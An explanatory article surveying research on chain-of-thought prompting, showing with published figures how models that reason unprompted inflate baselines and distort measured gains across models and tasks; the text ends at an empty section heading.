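# Unprompted chain-of-thought reasoning in language models and its effect on few-shot comparisons

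## What a prompting comparison measures

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate reasoning steps, its chain of thought (CoT), before it gives a final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) named the technique and showed that it made large models more accurate on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems. Researchers measure its benefit by comparing a model's accuracy on the same questions with and without the technique. This comparison assumes that the model does not write out its reasoning unless prompted to, which was a mostly fair assumption in early 2022. Many later models write out their reasoning whether or not the prompt asks for it, and *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) found that some do so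 even when told not to. This spontaneous reasoning makes the comparison understate the technique's benefit, by an amount that varies between models.

### Tokens, models and written steps

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The program that runs the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Prompting studies often use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

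Developers first train a base model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, so it continues whatever text it receives. After a question, it may give an answer and then write another question. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) used the start of a new question as a stop signal for every model except OpenAI's InstructGPT, because the other models would otherwise keep producing questions and answers. InstructGPT was an early instruction-tuned model, meaning it had further training on instructions and suitable responses. Such a model responds to the prompt as a request, and the length of its reply is not fixed unless the evaluator sets a limit.

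Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks with a fixed number of layers. Each forward pass, one trip through the layers, produces one token. A layer processes all positions in the text at once, but it needs the output of the layer below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations a pass can perform in sequence, however long the question is. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the only way to get more sequential steps is to produce a token and feed it back in as input. Once a model has written "23 - 20 = 3", the 3 is part of its input and the next step can start from there. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports experiments on two synthetic tasks in which written tokens held intermediate values in this way.

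A transformer's depth limits how many computations it can do in sequence, but writing out T steps lets that number grow to T. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved formal versions of both claims in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without steps, a transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, the class that Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. With T steps, and an embedding size that grows with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can. Their experiments on small transformers were consistent with these results. A one-layer transformer could add bits modulo 2, a task that splits into parallel parts, without writing steps. Shallow networks needed written steps to compose a series of permutations or square a number repeatedly.

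Extra tokens alone do not explain much of the benefit. Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots as long as the equation needed for the problem, and accuracy was about the same as without the dots. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that transformers can do useful hidden computation over such filler tokens, but fillers do not let a transformer solve problems that shallow circuits cannot. On competition mathematics, He and colleagues erased the chains that open-weight reasoning models had written, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling a chain's tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing the chain, while shuffling its sentences did not lower accuracy.

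### One question in six prompts

The question here is a shortened form of one that Wei and colleagues used. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many apples does it have now?

| Condition | Kind | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | zero-shot | The apple question |
| Request for the answer alone | zero-shot | The apple question, then "Give only the final answer, without any working." |
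| Answer cue | zero-shot | The apple question, then "The answer is", for the model to complete |
| Answer-only examples | few-shot | "Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? The answer is 11." Then the apple question |
| Worked examples (few-shot CoT) | few-shot | The tennis question, then "Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11." Then the apple question |
| Zero-shot CoT | zero-shot | The apple question, then "Let's think step by step." |

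A zero-shot prompt has no solved examples and a few-shot prompt has several. The table shows only one example to save space, but Wei and colleagues used eight for most of their arithmetic tests. In their illustration, the model answered the apple question with 27 after an answer-only example, but wrote out both steps and reached 9 after a worked example. Their baseline was the answer-only form, which they called "standard prompting". Kojima and colleagues introduced zero-shot CoT and compared it mainly with the answer cue.

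Prompting methods differ in how strongly they constrain a model to answer directly. When a prompt ends with "The answer is", a base model will most likely continue with a number. A chat model receives the prompt as a finished message and starts a new reply, so the same cue constrains it only weakly. Answer-only examples set a pattern that the model may not copy. A request for a direct answer works only to the extent that the model complies, and a question alone leaves the form of the reply open.

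### The recurring benchmarks

Researchers run each prompt over a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers. A handful of benchmarks recur throughout this literature:

- GSM8K: grade-school mathematics word problems, each with a single number as its answer.
- MATH and MATH-500: competition mathematics, and a selection of 500 problems from it. Answers may be fractions, roots or whole expressions.
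- BIG-Bench Hard: 27 subtasks of logic and language, many of them with lettered options.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects.
- GPQA: graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote.
- HotpotQA: questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The answer is often a name.

### Gain, and what the baseline contains

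The gain from a technique is a difference in percentage points, where the baseline is the condition without the technique:

gain = accuracy with the technique − accuracy in the baseline

The gain from a prompting technique is measured against a baseline, so a change in baseline accuracy changes the gain even if accuracy with the technique stays the same. Kojima and colleagues tested zero-shot CoT on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need some inference, with two wordings of the cue that draws out the final answer. With cues that specified "Yes or No", accuracy was 12.7% in the baseline and 54.8% with zero-shot CoT, a gain of 42.1 points. With the plain "The answer is" type of cue, accuracy was 54.3% in the baseline and 52.3% with zero-shot CoT, a loss of 2 points. Most of this difference came from the baseline, since accuracy with zero-shot CoT differed by only 2.5 points between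 the two wordings.

Ariel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of baseline. In a requested baseline, the evaluator asks for a direct answer but doesn't restrict the model's output. In a forced baseline, the evaluator writes the start of the model's reply (prefilling) and cuts the reply off a few words later. Their prompts required the final answer in a box, so they prefilled the start of the box and let the model add at most 16 tokens, or 64 on HotpotQA, where some answers are long names.

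One of their MATH-500 questions is what number to multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. When asked for a final answer without working, one of Alibaba's Qwen models still explained the rule for dividing by a fraction before giving the correct answer, 3/2, in 84 tokens. Under the forced baseline, the same model wrote 10 × 3/2, which is wrong. With "Let's think step by step", it reached 3/2 in 218 tokens. On this question, chain-of-thought appears to improve accuracy only when compared with the forced baseline.

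When a requested baseline contains reasoning, the comparison understates how much reasoning helps, because the baseline already includes some of the benefit. Comparisons between models would still hold if every model did this to the same extent, but models differ. Suppose that model A answers 40% of questions correctly without written steps and 90% with them, while model B answers 60% and 90%. A gains 50 points and B gains 30. Now suppose that A reasons in writing on 60% of baseline questions, with its usual 90% success on those, while B never does. A's baseline becomes 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 90 = 70%, its gain drops to 20 points, and B now appears to benefit more. Ariel and colleagues roughly gauge how often a model reasons in the requested baseline by its long-answer share (w), the share of its requested answers that are longer than 16 tokens.

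Forcing an answer by starting the model's reply and cutting it short can also change how the model answers for reasons unrelated to the missing steps, so the difference between the two baselines does not measure the effect of reasoning alone.

### Finding the answer in the reply

Before scoring a reply, an evaluator has to find the answer in it, a step called answer extraction. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, gives the example of extracting "positive" from "This phrase is positive". For zero-shot CoT, Kojima and colleagues used a second prompt containing the question, the model's reasoning and a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". They took the first number that followed, so "probably 375 and 376" counted as 375. Few-shot prompting can work without a second prompt because the examples end in a fixed phrase for the model to copy.

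When extraction fails, a right answer in the wrong format is marked wrong. Ariel and colleagues therefore scored replies in two ways. Strict scoring accepts an answer only in the required box, and content scoring also accepts a correct answer outside it. In the requested baseline on GSM8K, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B got 11.4% under strict scoring and 40.2% under content scoring, mostly because it wrote the number without the box. With chain-of-thought it scored about 97% either way. Its gain was 85.4 points under strict scoring and 56.8 under content scoring, and the difference of nearly 29 points is almost entirely due to formatting. Human raters checked a sample of answers that only content scoring had credited and judged 98.1% of them correct, so content scoring does not seem to have been too lenient.

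The 12.7% on StrategyQA probably has a similar cause. Guessing on yes-or-no questions gets about half right, so a score that low suggests the extractor often found neither word in the reply.

### What a forced answer leaves in place

A forced baseline removes the written reasoning, but the model still computes inside each forward pass, and that computation can include intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then reached Austin. Researchers replaced the Texas representation with one for California, and the answer changed to Sacramento,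 which is good evidence that the model was using the intermediate step and had not just memorised the answer.

A single forward pass has room for a good deal of unwritten reasoning. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts an upper bound of 11,662 sequential elementary operations on one pass through Google's Gemma 3 27B at its maximum text length. Models learn to do much less than this, at least in planning. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) gave models a graph with several equal branches running out from a centre, named the end of one branch, and asked for the first node on the way to it. The model has to trace the branch back internally, because nothing near the centre marks the right one. With its hidden reasoning off and solved examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 did better than chance up to a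 depth of seven steps. Models trained to write out the backtracking solved graphs of twenty steps, the most that the researchers tried.

Many benchmark questions need fewer steps than that. In Ariel and colleagues' forced baseline, Alibaba's commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, scored 90.2% on a sample of 100 GSM8K questions. A prompting technique could therefore have raised that score by at most 9.8 points.

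## 2022–2023: from reasoning on request to reasoning unprompted

In early 2022, Wei and colleagues compared worked examples with answer-only examples. They used the same eight problems as examples for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. For the fifth, a multiple-choice algebra test called AQuA, they used four examples from its training set.

### A 39-point gain on GSM8K

The largest model in the study was Google's PaLM 540B, which has 540 billion parameters. It solved 17.9% of GSM8K problems when the examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 56.9% when the prompt contained eight worked examples. The previous best result, 55%, came from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, which researchers had trained on similar problems and paired with a verifier, a second model that judges candidate solutions. PaLM's result required neither that training nor a verifier.

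Scores improved most on problems with several steps. To check this, Wei and colleagues split another benchmark, MAWPS, into its four parts. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on the single-operation problems with either kind of example. On MultiArith, the part with problems that take several operations, its score rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. The single-operation problems, however, left less than six points to gain.

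Reasoning has to come before the answer to improve accuracy. Another Google model, LaMDA 137B, scored 6.5% on GSM8K in the baseline, 14.3% with worked examples, and 6.1% when the examples gave the answer before the reasoning. So when a model replies at length to a request for a direct answer, only the reasoning it writes before the answer can raise the baseline score.

The gain also depended on who wrote the solutions. Two other members of the team wrote their own for the same eight problems, and LaMDA then scored 15.5% and 17.6%. A deliberately terse version gave 11.1%. The spread was wider on a toy task in which several people flip a coin or leave it alone and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one author's solutions and 71.4% with another's, against a baseline of about 50%. Every version beat the baseline, but the margins varied so much that a single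 published gain is a rough figure even when the baseline is sound.

### How large a model had to be

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps only models with around 100 billion parameters. These are their results for three families of models, with the gain in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K, answer-only → worked examples | MultiArith, answer-only → worked examples |
|---|---|---|
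| LaMDA 8B | 3.2 → 1.6 (−1.6) | 5.2 → 2.4 (−2.8) |
| LaMDA 68B | 5.7 → 8.2 (+2.5) | 8.7 → 32.4 (+23.7) |
| LaMDA 137B | 6.5 → 14.3 (+7.8) | 7.6 → 44.9 (+37.3) |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 4.0 → 2.4 (−1.6) | 4.5 → 2.8 (−1.7) |
| GPT-3 175B | 15.6 → 46.9 (+31.3) | 33.8 → 91.7 (+57.9) |
| PaLM 8B | 4.9 → 4.1 (−0.8) | 4.2 → 15.8 (+11.6) |
| PaLM 62B | 9.6 → 29.9 (+20.3) | 7.3 → 73.7 (+66.4) |
| PaLM 540B | 17.9 → 56.9 (+39.0) | 42.2 → 94.7 (+52.5) |

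Size clearly mattered, but PaLM 62B's results do not fit a threshold at 100 billion parameters. Worked examples raised its score by 20 points on GSM8K, and on MultiArith it gained more from them than PaLM 540B did. The larger model was more accurate on MultiArith both with and without worked examples, and it gained less because its baseline was much higher. On other tests, the 62B model did slightly worse with worked examples, losing 1.5 points on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and 3.2 points on AQuA.

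Most of the smallest models lost accuracy when they wrote out steps. Wei and colleagues found their reasoning fluent but illogical. Many replies also had no final answer to extract, because the model repeated itself or never reached one. These missing answers probably explain a good part of the losses. On AQuA, the smallest LaMDA model fell from 23.5% to 8.3%, and since guessing among the five options would give 20%, a score that low is only possible if many replies contain no usable answer.

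To see what larger models did better, the team read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong solutions. The model had misunderstood the problem in 20, skipped a step in 18, and made other errors in 7. PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of the errors in every category. For example, one problem asks how many 6-inch pieces come from a wire 4 feet long. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches and answered 8.

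### One sentence in place of the examples

A few months later, Kojima and colleagues showed that a model did not need the examples. They wrote the question after "Q:" and began the answer, after "A:", with "Let's think step by step." The model continued from there, and they extracted the final answer in a second step. The baseline needed only one step because the cue "The answer (arabic numerals) is" came straight after "A:".

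Their main model was text-davinci-002, a version of InstructGPT that they and later authors often call GPT-3. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% with the answer cue to 78.7% with zero-shot CoT on the 600 problems of MultiArith, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. PaLM 540B also improved, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

Examples still helped if they contained reasoning. With eight worked examples, text-davinci-002 reached 93.0% on MultiArith, but with eight answer-only examples it reached only 33.8%, less than half of what the single sentence achieved. The gain from worked examples is therefore 59.2 points over answer-only examples or 75.3 points over the answer cue. If a paper reports only one of these gains, readers may not notice that its size depends on the choice of baseline.

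As in the earlier study, accuracy on easy questions improved little or not at all. On AddSub, a set of one-step addition and subtraction problems, it fell from 72.2% to 69.6%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, and the model's reasoning sometimes led to several plausible options without choosing one.

Kojima and colleagues also tested sixteen phrases on MultiArith. "First," gave 77.3% accuracy, nearly as high as the original "Let's think step by step", while "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, about the same as the baseline.

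### The assumption behind both baselines

Both studies assumed that a model would not reason in the baseline. Wei and colleagues described standard prompting this way: "The model gives the answer directly". Neither team reported how often that was true. Their prompts made it likely, though, because answer-only examples set a clear pattern and Kojima and colleagues placed their cue inside the reply. Kojima and colleagues also ignored everything after the first number, so a later explanation could not have changed the score. In this respect their design was close to Ariel and colleagues' forced baseline.

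The sixteen sentences come closer to testing the assumption. Three of them were irrelevant to the question, including "It's a beautiful day." and "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby." After these, text-davinci-002 could write freely before the second step asked for the answer, so it had the chance to reason unprompted. Yet its accuracy was between 13.1% and 17.5%, slightly below the baseline. This evidence is indirect, because the odd openings may themselves have lowered accuracy and the team did not report results for the question on its own. Still, it suggests that this model rarely did any useful reasoning without being prompted to, even though OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions.

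### A formatting instruction that cost 38 points

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a model trained for conversation, in November 2022. Shakarian, Koyyalamudi and colleagues (2023), in *An Independent Evaluation of ChatGPT on Mathematical Word Problems (MWP)*, found by accident how much it relied on written steps. To learn which features of an algebra problem make ChatGPT fail, they gave it the 1,000 problems in the DRAW-1K dataset. They sent the questions through an unofficial tool because OpenAI did not yet offer a programming interface. They told ChatGPT not to provide any work or explanation so that it would reply with only the final numbers.

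They ran this version in January 2023 and again in mid-February, after OpenAI announced better performance in mathematics. The January instruction had led to erratic replies, so they made the February one longer and more insistent. In a third run, also in February, they left the instruction out, and ChatGPT showed its working.

| Result, out of 1,000 problems | January, numbers only | February, numbers only | February, no instruction |
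|---|---|---|---|
| All values correct | 135 | 134 | 513 |
| Some values correct | 25 | 26 | 287 |
| No value correct | 831 | 830 | 186 |
| "No solution" | 9 | 10 | 14 |

Without the instruction, ChatGPT solved 51.3% of the problems completely, compared with 13.4% when it gave only numbers, a difference of 37.9 points. If partly correct answers also count as successes, as in the authors' failure rate, ChatGPT succeeded on 80% when it showed its working and 16% when it did not, a difference of 64 points. The third run used the paid version, ChatGPT Plus. The authors believed it was the same model with faster access but could not confirm this.

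ChatGPT still made mistakes when it wrote out its steps. One problem asks for two whole numbers, where the larger is three times the smaller and adding 20 to the smaller gives 6 more than the larger. ChatGPT set up the right equations and simplified them, but then lost a factor of 2 and answered 42 and 14 instead of 21 and 7. In all three runs, it failed more often on problems with more additions and subtractions. Having more unknowns raised the failure rate when ChatGPT gave only numbers, but no longer seemed to when it showed its working.

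The third run complicates the design of prompting experiments because ChatGPT reasoned even though the prompt included no added technique. A researcher who used that run as the baseline for "Let's think step by step" would have started from 51.3% instead of 13.4%.

### ChatGPT against two baselines

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, repeated Kojima and colleagues' comparison on ChatGPT and added a condition in which the model received only the question. The other two conditions paired the question with an answer cue or with "Let's think step by step". The twelve datasets covered arithmetic, commonsense, symbolic and other reasoning. On arithmetic, ChatGPT usually did best with the question alone, and it wrote out steps even though the prompt didn't ask for them.

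Their GSM8K results lead to opposite conclusions depending on the baseline. The GPT-3 figures are those of Kojima and colleagues for text-davinci-002.

| GSM8K | GPT-3 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | no result | 75.8% |
| Answer cue | 10.4% | 44.0% |
| Zero-shot CoT | 40.7% | 74.4% |
| Gain over question only | no result | −1.4 points |
| Gain over answer cue | +30.3 points | +30.4 points |

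Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question did not improve ChatGPT's accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with the question alone, a difference of about 18 of the 1,319 test questions, which could easily be chance. The same sentence did help when compared with the answer cue, improving ChatGPT's accuracy as much as GPT-3's. The two comparisons disagree entirely because ChatGPT scored 31.8 points higher with the question alone than with the answer cue.

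Chen and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting no longer works on ChatGPT for arithmetic. Users do not benefit from adding an instruction to reason step by step, but ChatGPT's accuracy still depended on written steps. It fell from 75.8% to 44.0% when the prompt steered the model towards giving only the answer.

The near-perfect match between the two gains is partly luck. When Kojima and colleagues used the plainer cue "The answer is", GPT-3's gain on GSM8K was 28.0 points instead of 30.3. The gains also differ as a share of each model's errors. Written steps removed about a third of GPT-3's errors, from a starting error rate of 89.6% with the original cue, and more than half of ChatGPT's, from a starting rate of 56.0%.

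The two models' gains over the answer cue differed more on MultiArith and AQuA than on GSM8K. On MultiArith, GPT-3 had gained 61.0 points from a very low baseline of 17.7%. Since scores cannot exceed 100%, ChatGPT could have matched that gain only if it had scored 39% or less with the cue. On AQuA, GPT-3 had gained 11.1 points, rising from 22.4%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing, to a still low 33.5%. The similar gains on GSM8K are therefore not evidence that written steps add a fixed number of points, but the GSM8K figures do show that the choice of baseline can determine whether any benefit appears.

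Chen and colleagues did not count how often ChatGPT reasoned in each condition or explain how they extracted answers from the question-only replies. A worked solution contains several numbers, and a rule that takes the first one would often pick an intermediate result. With 75.8% correct, extraction cannot have failed very often, but it may account for some of the remaining errors. The 44.0% could be too high or too low as a measure of accuracy without reasoning, because some replies may have contained steps despite the cue and others may have been marked wrong for the form of the answer.

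There is also no question-only result for GPT-3, so the comparison between the two models is incomplete. The results with irrelevant sentences suggest that leaving out the cue would have made little difference to GPT-3, at least on MultiArith, whereas it made a difference of more than 30 points to the newer model.

### Where ChatGPT waited to be asked

Chen and colleagues found two exceptions to ChatGPT's unprompted reasoning among their datasets, last-letter concatenation and tracking shuffled objects. In the first, the model has to join the last letters of the words in a few names, so that "Lady Gaga" becomes "ya". In the second, people swap objects several times and the model has to work out who ends up with what. Writing out steps helps with both tasks. Zero-shot CoT had raised GPT-3's accuracy from 0.2% to 57.6% on four-word letter problems and from 31.3% to 52.4% on shuffled objects.

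This also makes comparisons between tasks unreliable, even within one model. When the baseline is the question alone, chain-of-thought prompting appears to help ChatGPT with letter and object tasks but not with arithmetic. ChatGPT was already reasoning through the arithmetic questions unprompted, so the lack of improvement doesn't show that arithmetic no longer requires reasoning. Chen and colleagues suspected that ChatGPT had been trained on the arithmetic datasets together with instructions to reason, and had learned to follow those instructions even when they weren't given.

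### Counting the reasoning, then stopping it

In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 150 new problems modelled on the cognitive reflection test. Psychologists use this test to see whether people check an answer that comes to mind too easily. One problem describes a colony of bats that doubles every day and fills a cave after 60 days, and asks when the cave was half full. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

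The researchers scored every reply by hand, so the results do not depend on a rule for extracting answers. They sorted the replies into correct answers, answers that fell for the trap, and other errors, and recorded whether the model had written out reasoning. They also gave the tasks to people, and kept 455 participants after excluding those who had used a language model or other outside help.

| | Correct | Fell for the trap | Wrote out reasoning |
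|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | not applicable |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 97% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 85% |

GPT-3-davinci-003, the most capable of the older models, never wrote out its reasoning, while both ChatGPT models nearly always did. The older models received the task between "Question:" and "Answer:", while the ChatGPT models received it as a plain message. This difference in format may explain some of the jump from 0% to 97%, but probably not all of it. Later papers treat this behaviour as normal. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) describes ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 as reasoning by default when given reasoning problems, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) describes newer reasoning models as doing so consistently.

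Hagendorff and colleagues then tried both increasing and reducing the amount of reasoning. When they added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", GPT-3-davinci-003 reasoned on every task, and its accuracy rose from 5% to 28%. It gave the trap answer in 29% of cases instead of 80%, but many of its attempts were poorly planned or went wrong along the way, and other errors rose from 15% to 43%.

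For the ChatGPT models, they asked for the shortest possible answer and added "do not explain your reasoning". Both models stopped writing out any reasoning. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell by 7 points, to 88%, and the model now fell for the trap in 10% of cases. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy changed by 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

These losses are small next to the 38 points in Shakarian and colleagues' algebra problems, probably because the reflection problems are tricky but short. For the bats, the model only has to subtract one day from the total. GPT-3-davinci-003 could learn this shortcut from examples, and its accuracy on the doubling problems rose from 12% to 92% with seven solved problems in its prompt. Hagendorff and colleagues thought ChatGPT's training data probably included enough similar tasks for it to answer them directly. They also tested the models on 50 questions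 with a false assumption hidden in the wording, which required general knowledge but no mathematics. ChatGPT-3.5 got 74% right and ChatGPT-4 got 88%, compared with 18% for GPT-3-davinci-003, so written steps accounted for only part of the improvement.

How often a model reasons unprompted is therefore a poor guide to how much its baseline is distorted. ChatGPT-3.5 reasoned on nearly all of the reflection problems, yet its score hardly depended on that reasoning. The distortion is large only when the model reasons often and cannot answer the questions well without written steps, as on GSM8K. In 2023, at least, a researcher could still remove the reasoning by asking. When the prompt told them not to explain, neither ChatGPT model wrote out any reasoning on the 150 problems.

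## 2022–2026: how training made written reasoning the default

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 seems to have rarely reasoned usefully unless prompted to, but ChatGPT often did so unprompted. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so outside researchers have had to infer the cause of this difference from the model's behaviour or from experiments on other models.

Other chat models also write out their reasoning without being asked. When Ariel and colleagues asked 29 open-weight models for the final answer to GSM8K problems, without saying whether to show working, almost every reply was longer than 16 tokens. Some of that length may be padding rather than reasoning. The models ranged from Meta's Llama 2 chat models of 2023 to releases from 2025 and later, so the cause can't be specific to OpenAI or to training methods that spread only after 2023.

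### Memorised instructions

Chen and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote out steps unprompted on arithmetic questions but not on letter or object tasks. They suspected that it had memorised an instruction to reason and followed it whenever it recognised an arithmetic question. They also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which disclosed that the company had mixed the training sets of GSM8K and MATH into that model's data. They suggested using this behaviour to detect training data, since a developer has probably trained its model on any dataset where the model reasons unprompted.

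The idea fits the data developers had at the time. *The COT COLLECTION* (Kim, Joo and colleagues, 2023) lists nine public datasets that came with written reasoning, including GSM8K and AQuA but not the letter and object tasks.

Other results fit less well. On date understanding, which requires calendar calculations, ChatGPT scored 68.0% with the question alone, about 46% with an answer cue and 70.7% with zero-shot CoT. GSM8K shows the same pattern, which suggests that ChatGPT was already reasoning about dates unprompted, although Chen and colleagues counted date understanding among the tasks that still needed prompting. ChatGPT also reasoned on nearly all of Hagendorff and colleagues' reflection problems. These were new, so it can't have memorised them, though it could still have recognised their type.

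Ariel and colleagues found that models wrote long answers more often on harder questions, even though the prompt asked for no working. This is also evidence against a memorised trigger, which should work equally well on easy and hard questions from the same dataset. They rated a question's difficulty for one model by how often the other models got it wrong in the forced baseline. On both GSM8K and MATH-500, each extra 10 points of difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11, so a question 50 points harder had about 1.7 times the odds.

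Memorisation may therefore explain part of ChatGPT's behaviour, but probably only in the loose sense that the model has learned which kinds of question usually come with a worked solution. This is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. It also makes the proposed detector unreliable, because a model could reason unprompted on a dataset it has never seen.

### Reasoning paths in pretrained models

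A model may be able to reason without a prompt well before it does so by default. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, looked for reasoning in base models, which have only been through pretraining. They changed how the program picks tokens and left the prompt as a bare question. Their method, CoT-decoding, works like this:

1. Give the model the question after "Q:" and let it continue after "A:".
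2. Take the ten most probable first tokens of the reply, not just the top one.
3. Continue from each of them with greedy decoding, which produces ten replies.
4. Find the final answer in each reply. For every token of that answer, subtract the probability of the runner-up token from the probability of the top token, then average these margins.
5. Keep the reply with the highest average.

If n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two candidates at each of them, the score is:

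score = (1/n) × Σ (p₁ − p₂)

Suppose an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.90, and the second most likely tokens at those positions have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.06. The margins are 0.92 and 0.84, and the score is their average, 0.88. A high score means that the model gave little probability to any other answer when it wrote this one.

One of their GSM8K examples asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 but every second one costs 60% of that. The right answer is $64. These are some of the replies from the pretrained version of Google's PaLM 2 Large:

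| Rank of the first token | Reply | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy decoding) | $60.00 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | A sentence giving $60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | A sentence giving $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Works out the full price of 80, subtracts a discount of 16 and gives $64 | 0.994 |

A vote among these replies would have produced $60. The reasoning can also be very short. When Wang and Zhou asked whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year, greedy decoding gave "odd", but a reply that began with the year 1964 answered "even" and scored 0.949.

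On the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the highest-scoring replies contained reasoning. Choosing the highest-scoring reply gave 72% accuracy, compared with 44% for greedy decoding. Choosing the most probable reply gave only 37%, so the model could produce the reasoning but did not assign it the highest probability. On the full test set, CoT-decoding raised PaLM 2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the instruction-tuned version's 67.8% with greedy decoding. Sampling ten replies at random and taking a majority vote gave 40.6%, because the first token rarely varied enough to start a different kind of reply.

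The gains were smaller on artificial tasks with many steps. CoT-decoding raised accuracy from 70% to 94% with two possible coin flips, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Correct reasoning usually appeared when a problem took one or two steps, but was hard to find when it took three or more. Wang and Zhou think this reflects what is common in pretraining text. That would also explain why ChatGPT had difficulty with letters and shuffled objects, since people publish far more worked arithmetic than worked letter puzzles. The contrast between tasks is therefore weak evidence for memorised instructions, because the mix of pretraining text would predict it too.

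Wang and Zhou also ran the method on two versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral:

| Task | Pretrained: greedy → CoT-decoding | Instruction-tuned: greedy → CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9% → 25.1% | 31.2% → 38.2% |
| MultiArith | 14.3% → 45.7% | 37.8% → 66.5% |
| Even or odd birth year | 35.0% → 66.0% | 62.2% → 73.5% |

The tuned model did better with greedy decoding on every task and gained less from searching over alternative first tokens. The number of first tokens searched also mattered less in tuned models. Wang and Zhou conclude that tuning moves most of the reasoning into the first few candidates. If so, pretraining supplies the ability to reason unprompted, and later training makes reasoning the most probable way to begin a response. Even after tuning, Mistral-7B still sometimes tried to answer directly.

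### Qwen models that need no template

Some pretrained models already solve mathematics problems well when given only the question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math base models with and without a template, the fixed text that an evaluator puts around a question. The R1 template presents a conversation in which an assistant thinks before answering. The Qwen template includes an instruction to reason step by step.

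| Prompt | 1.5B model: MATH-500 | 1.5B model: average of five benchmarks | 7B model: MATH-500 | 7B model: average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 50.4% | 19.7% | 61.6% | 23.8% |
| R1 template | 21.2% | 7.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen template | 33.0% | 24.2% | 50.6% | 26.5% |
| Question only | 61.8% | 33.1% | 69.0% | 38.2% |

Both models did best with the question alone, and the larger one lost 18 points on MATH-500 when the template asked for step-by-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues did not count how many replies to the question alone contained reasoning, but most probably did, because competition problems are hard to solve in a few tokens. The median model in Ariel and colleagues' panel scored 22.3% on the numeric questions of MATH-500 when forced to answer directly.

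Alibaba included question-and-answer pairs from chat data in the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Math. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba joined each question to its answer as continuous text, which would teach a model to follow a question with a solution. If so, these "base" models had already received something close to instruction tuning. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model, behaved more like an ordinary text predictor and was the least likely of the tested models to answer the question at all without a template.

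Even in a model labeled "base", a behavior may come from solutions that the developer added to the pretraining data.

### Tuning on written solutions

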